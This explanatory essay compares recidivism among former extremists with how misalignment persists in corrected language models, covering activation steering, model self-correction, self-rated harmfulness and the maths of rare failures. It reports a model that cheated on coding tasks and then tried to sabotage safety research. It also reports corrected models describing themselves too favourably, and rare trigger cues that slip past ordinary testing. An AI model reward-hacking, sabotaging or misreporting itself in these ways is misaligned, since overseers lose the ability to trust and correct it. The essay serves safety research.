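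Stress has no clear counterpart in AI models. It changes a person's body, so a remark that usually leaves someone calm can provoke them on a bad day. A model with fixed weights assigns the same probabilities to its possible answers each time it receives the same prompt. A developer could write a prompt about an urgent deadline or an abusive user, but that would be another cue in the text. The research on cortisol, ice water and sad music therefore gives no reason to expect a model to relapse under pressure.

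The nearest experimental equivalent to stress may be *activation steering*, in which researchers add a signal to a model's activations while it writes. This changes the network's internal state without changing the prompt, much as stress changes a person without changing their situation. Unlike stress, it happens only when someone with access to the network does it deliberately.

Time also affects the two cases differently. An animal's extinguished fear can return after a delay, without new shocks. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) looked for this effect in simplified versions of the transformer, the design behind most language models. In one version, repeating a signal without its usual outcome removed 97 percent of the learned response. None of the versions showed a real recovery after a delay, and the largest average rise across 60 trained models in 20 settings was 0.29 percent.

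Further training is harder to compare, because its human equivalent could be almost any new experience. A former member who spends a month with old comrades resembles a model trained again on bad examples. But models can also become less safe after training on school mathematics, and there is no evidence that a mathematics course makes former extremists more likely to return to extremism. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* cites older experiments in which training simple networks on unrelated associations restored forgotten ones, so some such effects may occur only in networks.

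### Noticing and resisting an unwanted response

Darren, the truck driver, catches himself making a racist assumption about another driver and tells himself to let it go. A true counterpart would be a model that begins an unwanted response because of its earlier training, detects it and responds differently.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found something that resembles part of this. They asked Llama-3.3-70B practical questions while steering it towards an unrelated topic. In one case, they asked about calculating probability while steering the model towards body positions. It began writing about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better answer, although the steering continued.

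Under steering, the larger model restarted and improved in 3.8 percent of its replies, compared with less than 1 percent for each of four smaller models. Instructing it to return to the topic if it strayed raised this to 14.8 percent. Without steering, none of 7,892 replies contained a restart. Switching off 26 internal features associated with self-correction reduced the rate of restarts by a quarter, which suggests that these features help to cause restarts.

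The restarts seem to depend largely on the text the model has already written. When the researchers gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it attempted to correct itself 7 to 13.5 percent of the time, and nearly all of those attempts succeeded. The steered model attempted this only 2 to 3 percent of the time, and about half of its attempts succeeded. Jackson likewise reacted first and realized what he had done only afterwards, though it took him half an hour.

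McKenzie and colleagues also trained a smaller model on examples of self-correction. It tried to correct itself more often but was no more likely to succeed, so it had learned the wording of self-correction but not the skill. Prison officials have a similar problem with a letter of apology, which may show only that the prisoner has learned what to say.

This evidence is about distraction, because the researchers imposed an irrelevant topic. Darren's assumption came from his own past, and he resists it because he now rejects what it stands for, a motive with no equivalent in the experiment.

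Other studies show that models can describe their misbehaviour, which is also different from resisting it. OpenAI found that misaligned models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were adopting a "bad boy persona". Vaugrante and colleagues asked models to rate their own harmfulness in several ways. One was to answer an unrelated question in one language if they were harmless and in another if they were harmful. Across 15 models, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness.

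The models' self-ratings matched their measured harmfulness less closely after correction. For models misaligned by wrong trivia answers, self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14, a much larger drop than in measured harmfulness. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a corrected model's account of itself can still be too favourable, as a former extremist's can.

The training method PEARL comes closer to self-talk. It rewards a model for recovering from bad answers that a misaligned version of the model wrote. However, a high recovery rate doesn't show whether the model has anything like Darren's awareness that a thought is an old one.

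Researchers could test for a closer counterpart by giving corrected models a cue that revives their old behaviour and instructing half of them to watch for it. They would have to count the answers that begin badly and then recover, because a fall in bad answers might mean only that the instruction had made the models more cautious from the start.

### Low human rates and heavily used models

Courts convict few people of terrorism a second time, but that low rate depends on conditions that have no equivalent in a model. It is therefore weak grounds for expecting what remains in a corrected model to matter little. Former prisoners grow older, form new ties and live under supervision, and some have no group left to rejoin. A model doesn't age or form new ties. Developers can supervise it by monitoring its answers or blocking certain prompts, but human reoffending rates don't measure how well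 that works.

The two kinds of rate also count different things. A recidivism rate gives the share of people who reoffend over several years, and a misalignment rate gives the share of answers that are bad. To compare them, suppose that 2.5 percent of former offenders return to terrorism within ten years, and that each of them has ten opportunities a day. That makes 36,500 opportunities per person, so the chance of returning at any one of them, r, satisfies

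(1 − r)³⁶⁵⁰⁰ = 0.975

which gives an r of about 1 in 1.4 million. If a model misbehaved that rarely but gave 100 million answers a day, it would still misbehave about 70 times a day.

Now suppose that the model's failure rate is 1 in 100,000. It would fail about 1,000 times a day, yet a test with 10,000 ordinary prompts would probably find nothing, since

(1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

If a model fails on one prompt in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. If all the failures came from a cue that appears in one prompt in 10,000, the model would fail 10 percent of the time when the cue was present. Someone who knew the cue would need only 29 prompts containing it for the same chance of seeing a failure.

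Evans makes a similar point about scale. He told Qureshi that if a billion people use ChatGPT every month, even a 1-in-1,000 chance of seriously misaligned behaviour would affect many of them. If that is each user's chance in a given month, it would affect a million people a month. If it is the chance in each conversation, the number could be much higher.

Failures in copies of one model are also less independent than failures in people. Every copy has the same weights, so a prompt that works against one is likely to work against all, and anyone who finds it can publish it. For the same reason, developers can correct every copy they run by replacing the weights once.

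The number of failures doesn't measure the harm they do. One person who returns to terrorism can kill dozens of people, while many misaligned answers are absurd suggestions that a user will ignore. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans says some of these answers read almost like jokes. He also describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then tried to sabotage safety research in a real codebase. A thousand failures a day could be a nuisance in a chatbot but a serious danger in a system that changes software without human review.
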